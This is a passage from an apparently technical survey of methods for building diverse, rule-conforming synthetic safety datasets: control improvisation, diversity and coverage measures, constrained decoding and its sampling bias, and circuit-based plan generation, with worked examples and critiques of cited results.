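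The closest formal problem is control improvisation, which Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017) analyse in *Control Improvisation*. It grew out of software that improvises jazz, where the melodies had to follow the rules of harmony, resemble a reference tune and vary from one run to the next. An improviser is a program that makes random draws and meets three requirements:

- Every output obeys a hard constraint.
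- An output satisfies a soft constraint with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Each allowed output has a probability between λ and ρ.

Uniform drawing is the special case in which λ or ρ equals 1/N, where N is the number of allowed outputs. Let A be the number of these that also satisfy the soft constraint. Fremont and colleagues proved that an improviser exists exactly when

1/ρ ≤ N ≤ 1/λ, (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ A, and N − A ≤ ε/λ.

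These conditions come from adding up probabilities. For instance, if no output may have a probability above ρ, then A outputs can have a total probability of at most ρA, so ρA must be at least 1 − ε. When the conditions hold, an improviser can simply toss a biased coin to decide whether to satisfy the soft constraint, then draw uniformly from the outputs that match that decision.

Suppose a developer wants at least 75% of draws to be in English, because its reviewers read English best, and wants no plan to have a probability above 0.2%. This would take at least 0.75/0.002 = 375 English plans, but the rules allow only 288. The developer must either lower the English share to 57% or raise the cap to about 0.27%.

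The test requires exact counts, so it can be as hard as counting. Fremont and colleagues give efficient algorithms for when both constraints are finite automata (simple machines that read a text once with a fixed amount of memory) and for when one is a finite automaton and the other is an unambiguous grammar. The problem is #P-hard when both are unambiguous grammars.

### Labels and costs

Capping the probability of each output does not guarantee noticeable variety. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives the example of a security robot that can patrol through either of two rooms, with a million paths through the first and a thousand through the second. If the robot picks a path uniformly, it enters the first room 99.9% of the time, so an intruder can almost always predict where it will go. The tools setting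 is like the second room, since few of the allowed plans lead there.

Their version of the problem, labelled quantitative control improvisation, gives every output a label and a cost. For the robot, the label might be the room and the cost the travel time. For safety data, the label might be the setting and the cost the price of a review by a fluent speaker. The distribution must meet four conditions:

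1. Every output obeys the hard constraint.
2. The expected cost is at most c.
3. Each label has a probability between λ and ρ.
4. Within label i, each output has a probability between αᵢ and βᵢ.

The paper's toy example uses three-bit strings that contain at least one 1. A string's label is whether its number of 1s is odd or even, and its cost is its value as a binary number. Each label must have a probability of at least 0.2, and each string must have a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 within its label.

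A greedy construction finds the distribution with the lowest expected cost. Within each label, it gives every string the minimum probability of 0.1, then assigns the rest to the lowest-cost strings first, up to a maximum of 0.5 per string. This gives an expected cost of 2.2 for the odd strings and 4.1 for the even ones. It then divides probability between the labels in the same way, giving each its minimum of 0.2 and the rest to odd, which has the lower expected cost.

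| String | Label | Cost | Probability within label | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | odd | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 010 | odd | 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 100 | odd | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 111 | odd | 7 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 011 | even | 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | even | 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 110 | even | 6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The expected cost is 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 2.58. No distribution that meets the other three conditions has a lower expected cost, because each step puts as much probability as possible on the lowest-cost choice. The smallest feasible budget is therefore 2.58. Requiring more diversity raises the expected cost. If both labels had to be equally likely, the minimum would be 3.15, and a uniform draw from all seven strings has an expected cost of 4.

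Gittis and colleagues proved that this works in general. If label i has nᵢ allowed outputs, a suitable distribution exists exactly when

- the number of labels is between 1/ρ and 1/λ,
- every nᵢ is between 1/βᵢ and 1/αᵢ, and
- the greedy construction costs at most c.

### An impossible target

When plans are labeled by setting, the example specification has 480 plans for chat, 480 for chat with a system prompt and 96 for chat with tools. If the developer wants each setting to get between 30% and 40% of the draws, the number of labels must be between 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/0.3 = 3.33. There are 3 labels, so these shares are possible.

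Suppose the developer also wants no plan to exceed 0.5% of its setting's draws, so that no single scenario dominates. Each setting then needs at least 1/0.005 = 200 plans. Both chat settings have enough, but the tools setting has only 96. At least one plan there will have a probability of 1/96 (1.04%) or more within the setting, however the developer draws them.

The developer can learn this before anyone writes any text. The developer could then raise the cap for tools to 1.05% or relax the rule that tools occur only in English. Allowing one more language would give 192 plans, which is still too few, but allowing two more would give 288.

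### Large specifications

With many attributes, exact class sizes may be too hard to compute. For rules in the form of formulas, Gittis and colleagues give an approximate method that groups outputs into ranges of cost, estimates the size of each range with a counter such as ApproxMC, and draws from the ranges with a sampler such as UniGen. It needs only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, provided there aren't too many labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of two things happens. Either the method correctly reports that the targets are impossible, or it returns a sampler with these properties:

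- Every output obeys the hard constraint.
- Every label's probability is between λ and ρ, with no added error.
- The expected cost is at most (1 + ζ)c.
- Probabilities within a label may miss their bounds by a factor of up to 1 + γ.

The tolerances ζ and γ can be as small as the developer likes, but smaller ones take longer. The method may also accept targets that are slightly infeasible.

The label shares stay exact, which is useful for safety data. The guarantee for single outputs was very loose in the paper's tests, which used values of γ from 100 to 10,000. A cap of 1 in 100,000 on each route guaranteed only that no route would exceed 0.1% to 10% of the draws, depending on γ.

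Those tests had a robot cross a small grid, make deliveries and recharge at one of three stations. Without labels, the robot always used the same station. When the program had to send between 30% and 40% of routes to each station and make the routes as random as possible, it used the stations almost equally. The average cost of a route rose from 8.7 to 21.4, partly because the unlabelled program minimised cost, while the labelled one maximised randomness within a cost limit of 30. On an eight-by-eight grid, neither the exact nor the approximate method finished within 24 hours.

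### Maximum entropy

Choosing αᵢ and βᵢ for every label is awkward, but dropping them allows poor solutions. Gittis and colleagues describe a case with two labels that must be equally likely. Each label has one output of cost 1 and 1,000 outputs of cost 2, and the average cost may be at most 1.5. A program that returns only the two outputs of cost 1 meets these conditions.

Their remedy is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. Entropy is highest when many outputs have similar probabilities. Returning only the two low-cost outputs gives an entropy of 1 bit. Giving half of each label's probability to its low-cost output and spreading the other half evenly over its 1,000 higher-cost outputs gives about 7 bits, the most that the budget allows. Once a program has counted the outputs for each label and cost, it can find the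 highest-entropy distribution efficiently by convex optimisation.

For the example specification with shares between 30% and 40%, the maximum-entropy distribution gives tools 30% and each chat setting 35%, with uniform draws inside each setting. Its entropy H is 9.79 bits, the same as a uniform draw from about 886 plans (2ᴴ). A uniform draw from all 1,056 plans has an entropy of 10.04 bits. In a set of 10,000 examples, each tools plan would appear about 31 times and every other plan about seven times, so the diversity of the tools examples would depend much more on the writer's ability to vary the text.

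*Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses a minimum entropy as the randomness requirement for a series of decisions in a partly unpredictable environment. In the paper's example, a delivery drone tests another by flying as unpredictably as it can without hitting the other drone. A stricter soft constraint leaves less room for randomness. The same approach could suit simulated conversations in which the developer controls only one of the speakers.

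### From a distribution to a finite dataset

These theorems are about the distribution that examples are drawn from, and a finite dataset can miss a target that the distribution meets. If each example has exactly a 30% chance of being a tools example, a set of 1,000 contains 300 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Nearly half of such sets contain fewer than 300.

Full coverage is even harder to get from random draws. On average, 1,056 uniform draws reach only about 668 of the 1,056 plans. Reaching all of them takes an average of about 7,960 draws, because the last missing plan alone takes 1,056. Listing every plan takes exactly 1,056 steps.

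Quotas avoid the problem with shares. The developer fixes the number of examples for each setting in advance, then draws that many plans at random within the setting. The number of distinct plans still limits the size of the set. If only 96 distinct plans use tools, at least 30% of the set must use tools, and no plan may repeat, the set can have at most 96/0.3 = 320 plans.

### Pairwise coverage

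A specification with dozens of attributes allows more plans than any dataset could include. Software testers have the same problem with combinations of settings, and they often require only that every valid pair of values appear in at least one test. They call such a set of tests a covering array. One reason to expect testing pairs to work is that most software faults depend on only a few values at once. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that earlier analyses of fault reports found that testing all pairs would reveal over 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%.

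The example specification has 249 pairs of values from different attributes, such as (fraud, Hindi) or (fiction, full answer). Its rules forbid seven, leaving 242. Since there are 40 pairs of topic and language and each plan contains only one, a covering set needs at least 40 plans.

Full pairwise coverage needs 42 plans. With only 40, each topic would have a single English plan, and that plan would have to use tools, because tools must appear with every topic and occur only in English. English would then never appear in either chat setting, and covering those two pairs takes two more plans. A set of 42 can cover all the other pairs as well, so less than 4% of the allowed plans is enough. Covering every valid triple takes at least 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 plans.

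Finding the smallest covering set is hard for large specifications. *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling* (2025) gives an exact method for small and medium-sized formulas. Other programs find small sets but don't show how close their sizes are to the minimum, so *How Low Can We Go?* (2025) computes lower bounds on that minimum.

Uniform draws are again inefficient. Each of the eight pairs that combine a topic with tools appears in 12 of the 1,056 plans, so 42 uniform draws miss about five of them on average. Covering all 242 pairs with 95% probability takes about 450 draws. *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (2024) describes BAITAL, a sampler that reduces this problem by adjusting its weights based on the combinations it has already drawn.

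### Does coverage improve training data?

The most detailed evidence comes from images of handwritten digits. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its position on a 25-cell map derived from a second neural network. They looked for pairs of attribute values that appeared in the test images but not in the training images.

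Such gaps did indicate hard cases. When a network trained on upright digits was tested on digits turned by 45 degrees, it correctly classified 49% of those whose pairs all appeared in the training data, but only 18% of the others.

The case for choosing training data this way is weaker. Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits turned by 15 degrees and another on digits turned by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The broader training set left 232 of the 30,000 test images with an uncovered pair, compared with 1,337 for the narrower one. On the covered images, the network trained on the broader set was right 85% of the time, and the other was right 75% of the time. But the broader set was a third larger and included one of the test angles, so better coverage may not explain the higher accuracy.

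Fine-tuning a network only on images with uncovered pairs did not improve it, and mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample made the results worse. The researchers suggest that these images are edge cases that distort what the network learns about ordinary ones. Drawing images from anywhere in the map cells where the edge cases occurred did help. For safety data, this is a reason to add a missing combination along with ordinary examples close to it. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a more favourable result from an earlier study, in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

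### What each diversity measure misses

Full coverage doesn't measure how often each combination appears, so developers also use other measures of variety. For each common measure, the table gives a set that receives a misleading score. The distance between two plans is the share of the six attributes on which they differ.

| Measure | What it captures | A set that it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each attribute | How even the shares are | Each topic appears equally often but in only one language. Topic entropy is at its maximum of 3 bits and language entropy can reach 2.25 out of 2.32, but 32 of the 40 topic-language pairs are missing. |
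| Average distance between plans | How spread out the set is | Eight well-chosen plans, repeated 125 times each, score 0.70. A thousand uniform draws score 0.68 on average. |
| Average distance to the nearest other plan | How close the near-duplicates are | A set that uses all 1,056 plans twice scores 0. |
| Pairwise coverage | Whether each pair of values appears | A set made of 42 covering plans and 9,958 copies of one plan scores 100%. |

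In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) asked whether any measure avoids such failures. They required a measure to rise whenever the distance between two items grows, to be lower with a duplicate than with a new item in its place, and to change only slightly when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined has all three properties. The Vendi Score, a popular measure based on the entropy of a similarity matrix, fell from 1.941 to 1.916 in one example when they moved a point further from the others. They constructed two measures that have all three properties, but computing either is NP-hard.

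Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a practical measure for items that are points in Euclidean space, such as texts that a language model has turned into lists of numbers. The measure puts an identical hill of volume 1 on each point and takes their combined volume, counting any overlap once. Two points at distance r count as 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²) items, where σ sets how far apart two items must be to count as different. The exact measure has all three properties, and a fast randomised algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy. The problem is still open for arbitrary distances.

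Having good mathematical properties does not make a measure useful. Qin and colleagues tested usefulness by comparing measures with the number of faults found by 295,624 sets of software tests. For randomly drawn sets, coverage of value combinations explained 59% of the variation in faults found, averaged over 32 scenarios. Distance to the nearest other test explained 28%, and average distance explained 3%. But the sets ranged from 2 to 50 tests, and larger sets tend to cover more combinations and find more faults, so part of coverage's advantage probably comes from set size. When the sets were built to be spread out, the gap was much smaller, with coverage explaining 59%, distance to the nearest test 53%, and average distance 47%.

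### The choice of attributes

The main objection to all these targets is that they depend on which attributes someone chose. A safety set could include all 1,056 plans without any example in which the user is a child, because the specification has no attribute for age. A developer could also meet the impossible target for tools by adding a trivial attribute with three values, such as the final punctuation mark. That would raise the number of tools plans from 96 to 288 but add almost no variety.

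Whether coverage correlates with error can depend on a single attribute. In Cody and colleagues' experiments, the correlation disappeared when they left out the position on the map. The other attributes hardly change when an image is rotated, so they could not reflect what was causing the errors.

But every measure of diversity depends on such a choice. Distances between texts depend on the model that turns the texts into numbers, and Ban and colleagues' measure also depends on σ. A reviewer can at least read a list of attributes, notice that age is missing, and add it.

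Developers can also check which attributes predict a model's actual errors and keep those. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports that coverage predicts errors better with metric learning, which trains a model to place items of the same class close together and items of different classes further apart. But both approaches can use only the available data, so they offer little protection against a failure that depends on something nobody has thought to record.

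## Tests of language models that write under constraints

Once a developer has fixed a plan, a language model turns it into text. For purely formal rules, such as a required layout or a closed list of values, software can control the writing token by token so that the text cannot break the rule. Researchers have tested such methods on computer code, database queries, molecules and logic puzzles. None of the tests in this section used safety data, and most used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than today's best models. But the main problem the researchers study is mathematical and can affect any language model.

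### How masking distorts the text

Constrained decoding adds a step, called masking, before a language model samples each token. A program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. For example, if the text must be a JSON object, the first token has to be an opening brace, even if the model gave it a low probability.

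Masking blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid string, but it does not adjust for how likely the model is to complete one. Suppose the only valid strings are "aa" and "bb", and a model starts with "a" with probability 0.9 and with "b" with probability 0.1. After "a" it writes a second "a" with probability 0.01, and after "b" it writes a second "b" with probability 0.9. Without masking, it produces "aa" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "bb" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correct shares among valid strings are about 9% "aa" and 91% "bb". Masking allows both first letters, because each can lead to a valid string, and then forces the second, which produces 90% "aa" and 10% "bb".

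In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the general formula. The correct probability of the next token is

Q(token | text so far) ∝ P(token | text so far) · c(text so far, token),

where P is the model's own probability and c is the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a valid text. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. In the example, c is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". It follows that masking does no harm when c is the same for every permitted token, which is roughly the case for a model that nearly always follows the format anyway.

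Park and colleagues asked the language model Mixtral for binary strings ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then used masking to impose a grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Only 30% of the strings now ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0, masking forced it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect of the same grammar on a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings. With masking, the model writes 00000 half the time instead of the correct 1/17 of the time.

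The same thing can happen to plans. Suppose a language model fills in the example specification by choosing uniformly among the three settings and then uniformly among the five languages. Discarding the plans that use tools in a language other than English leaves 9.1% of plans with tools and 27% in English. Masking instead forces English whenever the model has chosen tools, so 33% of plans use tools and 47% are in English. If the model chose the language first, masking would leave 6.7% of plans with tools. Every plan obeys the rule in all three cases, but the shares depend on the method and the order in which the model chooses the attributes.

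Discarding invalid texts, like coin tossing for plans, gives exactly the right shares but can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 obeyed the paper's grammar. A program also cannot calculate c directly, because a language model's probability for the last token depends on all the earlier ones. The table that counts the strings of a grammar works because each part can be counted separately.

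Masking can also fail to produce valid text, for example when a model keeps opening brackets, each of which is permitted, until it reaches its length limit. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that masking produced valid function calls within 128 tokens between 95.3% and 99.2% of the time, depending on the format and settings. They raised this to 100% by working backwards from the length limit to find which positions in the format can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens. This took 10% longer than unconstrained writing, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking. The method only works for formats that a finite automaton can describe, but there is little reason to accept invalid output in those formats.

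### Repairing the distortion

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from the texts it draws. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every permitted beginning and draws a text. It then works back from the end of that text, lowering its estimates by the probability of the tokens it had to block. The next draw uses the new estimates. If the first draw in the example is "aa", the estimate of c after "a" falls to 0.01, and the next draw starts with "a" only 8% of the time. Once "bb" has also been drawn, the probabilities are exactly right.

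They proved that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of draws grows. But the probabilities can get worse before they converge. If the first draw is "bb", the estimate after "b" falls to 0.9 while the one after "a" stays at 1, so the chance of "aa" rises from 90% to 91%. Convergence can take thousands of draws. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 draws from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than 100 draws from plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the slowness to the number of possible errors, which can grow exponentially with length and which the algorithm must find one by one. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a variant that backtracks and revises earlier choices within the same text. This variant came closer to the correct distribution than ASAp on all four of the paper's datasets.

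Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one valid text and revises it repeatedly:

1. Write a text w with masking.
2. Cut it at a random point and write a new ending with masking, which gives a text w′.
3. Replace w with w′ with probability min{1, P(w′)q(w | w′) / (P(w)q(w′ | w))}, where q is the probability of proposing one text from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the last text.

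The total probability of all valid texts, which nobody can calculate, cancels out of the fraction in step 3. Every result is valid, and the distribution of results moves steadily toward the correct one. In the simplest version, the cut always comes at the beginning. In the example, this version always accepts a move from "aa" to "bb" but accepts the reverse move only once in 90 times. After ten steps the chance of "aa" is still 34%, and it takes about 40 steps to fall to 10%. Each step can take as much computation as writing a whole text.

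After ten steps on programming tasks, this version reduced the measured distance from the correct distribution by a factor of about 5 relative to masking, and the other two versions reduced it by factors of 2.1 and 2.4. The measure includes the same unknown constant for every method, so it ranks the methods correctly, but the factors mean little.

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts in parallel. At each step it multiplies each text's weight by Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, then copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. A low Z means that the model is unlikely to continue the text validly. In the example, Z is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". Nine texts that start with "a" therefore have a total weight of 0.09, and one text that starts with "b" has a weight of 0.9, which gives the correct shares. But there is a 35% chance that none of ten texts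 starts with "b", in which case weighting cannot correct the shares.

Calculating Z exactly means checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid this by estimating it:

1. Draw a token. If it breaks the rule, delete it and draw again until a valid one comes up. Keep that token for the text.
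2. Continue in the same way until a valid token comes up again.
3. Estimate Z as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where ψ is the total probability of the tokens deleted in step 1 and n is the number deleted in both steps.

They proved that this estimate is correct on average, so the shares converge to the right ones as the number of parallel texts grows. Their sampler typically checks two or three tokens per step. Without the weights, the sampler took 0.13 seconds per text on a pattern-matching task, while checking the whole vocabulary took 6.91 seconds.

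With sequential Monte Carlo, the corrected method, and five parallel texts, 90% of JSON documents matched their specification, compared with 78% with uncorrected constraints and 68% without constraints. Each document took 10.5 seconds, compared with 3.8 and 2.4 seconds. The checker could detect only some violations before a document was complete, which helps explain why the corrected method fell short of 100%. For database queries, sequential Monte Carlo was only slightly more accurate than drawing ten queries and discarding the invalid ones. It got 60.8% of queries right in 5.3 seconds each, compared with 60.0% in 2.8 seconds.

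Dang and colleagues improve the choice of tokens by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. They calculate the exact chance of a valid ending under the simpler model and use it to approximate c. With 16 texts written in parallel, this raised accuracy on function calls from 69.7% to 71.6%, but writing took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints.

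*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the most useful repair for making a dataset, because every text the method returns, including the first, has exactly the right distribution. The model writes without a mask, and the program discards invalid texts. The program also records every forbidden token the model could have written along the way and removes those tokens' probability from all later attempts. In the example, the first valid string takes about two attempts on average, compared with ten for simple discarding. Once the program has seen both first letters, every attempt succeeds.

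On an XML task, the method needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while simply discarding invalid files did not produce 100 in 2,000 attempts. The method works poorly when violations appear only late in a text, as they would with a rule about how a response must end, because each failure then rules out very little. In one SQL test, no exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

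The table shows how often each method returns "aa" in the example.

| Method | Chance of "aa" |
|---|---|
| Correct share | 9% |
| Masking | 90% |
| ASAp, after drawing "aa" and "bb" once each | 9% |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | 34% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 texts with exact weights | 39% |
| Adaptive rejection of whole texts | 9% |

### Training the model to fit the format

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the sampler. For each input, the model writes three valid outputs at random, and a search for high-probability texts adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model, running without the mask, then scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how probable the input is given the output. The second score penalises outputs so generic that they could answer almost anything. Reinforcement learning makes an output more probable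 if it scores above the average of the other three.

The tests covered translation into sign-language notation, classification of scientific abstracts and finding names in text. The method beat ordinary masking on every task and at every model size, by 9.8 points on average. Training with only one of the two scores sometimes made the model worse than before training. The trained model writes only one text per input, while the sampling methods in the comparison write about ten.

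This method neither aims nor guarantees to preserve the original model's distribution. The tests always used the most probable token, so they provide no evidence about the variety of the outputs. The developer also has to repeat the training whenever the grammar changes, which would be a drawback for safety data if the policy and its format change often.

### Does a better sampler give more varied text?

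All the sampling repairs aim to reproduce the outputs the model would have produced if it had followed the rule, and those outputs may not be varied. If a model starts most of its refusals with the same apology, an exact sampler will reproduce that pattern.

The best evidence on variety comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by running it on many mutated inputs. A more varied set of starting inputs should cause more of the program's code to run. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 starting inputs with each method and ran a fuzzer on them five times, for an hour each time.

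| Starting inputs | SQLite branches reached | XML parser branches reached |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Best Markov chain, 10 steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

Strings generated at random from the grammar, without a language model, reached the fewest branches, which suggests that a grammar alone may not produce useful variety. In a similar XML test, Parys and colleagues found that inputs from their exact method reached about 7,985 lines of code, compared with 7,965 for the Markov chain and 7,115 for masking.

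So masking seems to reduce useful variety, but a closer match to the model's distribution doesn't always increase it. On SQLite, the version of the Markov chain that ended up furthest from the correct distribution reached the most branches, although the differences between versions were small. This version tends to rewrite a text from the points where the model was most uncertain, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that it explores more variants of the same text. The evidence from chemistry is weaker, because the average distance between molecules was 0.85 for Parys and colleagues' method and 0.82 for masking, a difference well within the variation between runs.

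### Valid text with the wrong meaning

Text that obeys a grammar can still be wrong. In Parys and colleagues' tests, the queries obeyed a grammar for SQL, but only 58% returned the right answer with exact sampling, and 53% with masking. Similarly, some of the strings that obeyed a grammar for molecules did not describe real ones. A chemistry program could read 87% of the strings from exact sampling and 70% of those from masking.

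Masking can even reverse the meaning of a model's output. Tuccio and colleagues give the example of a model that would have written "great" or "huge", but whose grammar forbids both words. Of the permitted words, "real" is slightly more probable than "major", so the model writes "real" and continues with "disaster". The correct output was "major success".

A poorly designed format could do more damage in safety data. Suppose the format requires every response to start with a numbered list of steps. A model that would have refused a harmful request can't write its refusal, because the mask blocks the first word, and it may write the steps instead. A developer can avoid this by including refusals in the format and choosing the kind of response before the model starts writing.

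### A circuit that produces only valid plans

In *CircuitSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a probabilistic circuit samples a plan, and a language model then writes the text from it. The circuit is a network whose nodes either choose between branches according to weights or combine independently sampled parts.

For the example specification, the circuit could draw a topic, a framing, an intent-response pair and a setting-language pair. To draw the setting-language pair, it would first choose between tools and chat. The tools branch allows only English, while the chat branch allows either chat setting and any of the five languages. A plan that combines tools with Hindi therefore has probability zero, whatever the weights are. A solver can build such a circuit automatically from a logical formula. The circuit provides the same kind of guarantee as a SAT sampler, but it can also calculate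 the exact probability of any combination of values in a single pass.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. A compiler turns the hard constraints into a circuit.
2. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, writes examples together with their plans, and a program discards the invalid plans. This produced 100,000 plans.
3. The program sets each branch's weight to the share of these plans that take it, so that the circuit reproduces the larger model's habits.
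4. An optimiser changes the weights as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, so that chosen features reach their minimum shares.
5. The circuit draws plans, and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes them up. It has been fine-tuned on the examples from step 2, and a mask blocks tokens that don't fit the values in the plan.

The circuit can grow exponentially with how densely the rules link the attributes. Cheng and colleagues found that people usually write schemas with few such links. Building and reweighting the circuits took about four hours.

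### Are the shares linear in the weights?

Step 4 relies on the claim that each feature's share is a linear function of the weights. If that were true, the weights that meet the targets would form a convex set (the average of any two acceptable solutions would also be acceptable), and an optimiser could reliably find the best solution.

The claim is false for nested circuits. Let t be the weight of the tools branch and e the weight of English within the chat branch. The share of English is t + (1 − t)e, which contains a product because a plan must take two branches in a row to reach English in chat. Suppose the target is at least 80% English. The weights t = 0.8 and e = 0 meet it, and so do t = 0 and e = 0.8, but their average, t = 0.4 and e = 0.4, gives only 64%.

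The problem becomes convex when it is written in terms of the probability of reaching each branch. Let x be the probability that a plan uses tools and y the probability that it uses chat in English. The share of English is then x + y, which is linear. The two solutions above become x = 0.8, y = 0 and x = 0, y = 0.8, and their average still gives 80%. The weights are t = x and e = y/(1 − x). The KL divergence is also convex in these probabilities. Cheng and colleagues correctly describe the shares as products of weights in their appendix and suggest this restatement there, but in the main text they present the problem as linear in the weights.

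Some targets remain nonlinear even after the restatement. The circuit above draws topic and language independently, so the share of examples that are both about fraud and in Hindi is the share about fraud times the share in Hindi. Controlling such a combination directly would require a separate branch, and covering many combinations would make the circuit much larger. For a specification with only 1,056 plans, it is simpler to give each plan its own probability, because every share is then a sum of plan probabilities.

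### What CircuitSynth achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on WebNLG, DART, and ZebraLogic. The task in WebNLG is to write sentences from database facts, DART uses facts from web tables instead, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles. Schema validity is the share of outputs that parse and conform to the schema. Precision is the share of facts in the text that match the plan. Rare-combination coverage measures how many unusual combinations of values appear. Apart from circuits, TreeSynth had the highest validity of the competing systems. It divides the space of examples into a tree and samples from its leaves.

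| Dataset | Method | Schema validity | Precision | Rare-combination coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | Llama-3.1-8B alone | 76.4% | 0.82 | 15.2% |
| WebNLG | TreeSynth | 96.8% | 0.91 | 35.2% |
| WebNLG | CircuitSynth | 100% | 0.99 | 52.1% |
| DART | Llama-3.1-8B alone | 64.2% | 0.74 | 9.5% |
| DART | TreeSynth | 92.4% | 0.86 | 25.1% |
| DART | CircuitSynth | 100% | 0.97 | 46.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Llama-3.1-8B alone | 12.4% | 0.55 | 2.1% |
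| ZebraLogic | TreeSynth | 81.2% | 0.78 | 18.5% |
| ZebraLogic | CircuitSynth | 100% | 0.98 | 42.5% |

The construction should produce this perfect validity. A circuit without the larger model's plans also reached 100%, but it covered only 7% to 11% of the rare combinations, so valid plans don't provide coverage by themselves. Removing the compiled rules instead lowered validity, to 32.5% on ZebraLogic.

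In a separate comparison, reweighting reduced the gap to the target distribution from 0.24 to 0.09 without adding any violations. Even the best results lack roughly half of the rare combinations, possibly because the optimiser controls the average shares of chosen features, and a feature can reach its target share while many of its combinations with other features never occur.

Precision below 1 is the more serious result for safety data. It means that 1% to 3% of the facts in the text did not match the plan, even though the plan was valid and a mask restricted the writing. Precision also doesn't count facts that the writer left out. The facts tested were simple, such as where an astronaut was born, and are much easier to get right than whether a request is harmful.

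Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports an overall precision of 0.98 for ZebraLogic, but 1.00 at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard). TreeSynth's overall validity of 81.2% is the same as its figure for hard puzzles, but the average over all three levels would be about 86%. The gap between the two systems is therefore probably smaller than in the main results.

Some evidence suggests that the better data also helped a model trained on it. On ZebraLogic, such a model needed 2.35 bits per token to predict text, compared with 3.12 for a model trained on TreeSynth's data. But predicting puzzle solutions well is very different from behaving well when a user asks for something dangerous.

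### Discarding or repairing invalid examples

A developer who doesn't want to build a circuit can let any generator propose examples and deal with the invalid ones afterwards. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes a system that can do this in two ways. The system creates artificial learning tasks, each consisting of a logical constraint and a dataset that obeys it. Where a constraint links inputs to outputs, a solver first checks that every input has at least one permitted output. The same check would be useful for a safety policy, since contradictory rules can leave some requests with no acceptable response.

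The system can then filter invalid examples by replacing each with a new draw, or repair them by changing each to the nearest valid output. For yes-or-no attributes, "nearest" means changing the fewest values, and a solver finds the exact minimum. Filtering keeps the generator's relative probabilities but is slow when few outputs are valid. Repair always succeeds but changes those probabilities, much as masking does. In the earlier example, where the language model chooses the setting and language with equal probabilities, tools make up 6.7% of the set if repair always changes the setting of an invalid plan, and 33% if it always changes the language. Which change counts as smaller can depend on how the developer encoded the attributes in bits.

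The system also lets researchers vary the difficulty of the constraint separately from the difficulty of the data, for example by changing the number of clauses per variable. With yes-or-no outputs, a model that generates its outputs one at a time learned the constraints from examples alone and almost never broke them. This supports the idea that a model can learn a rule from a dataset in which every example follows it. But the rules were logical formulas, and the model could observe every attribute in them.

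### When a language model chooses the attributes

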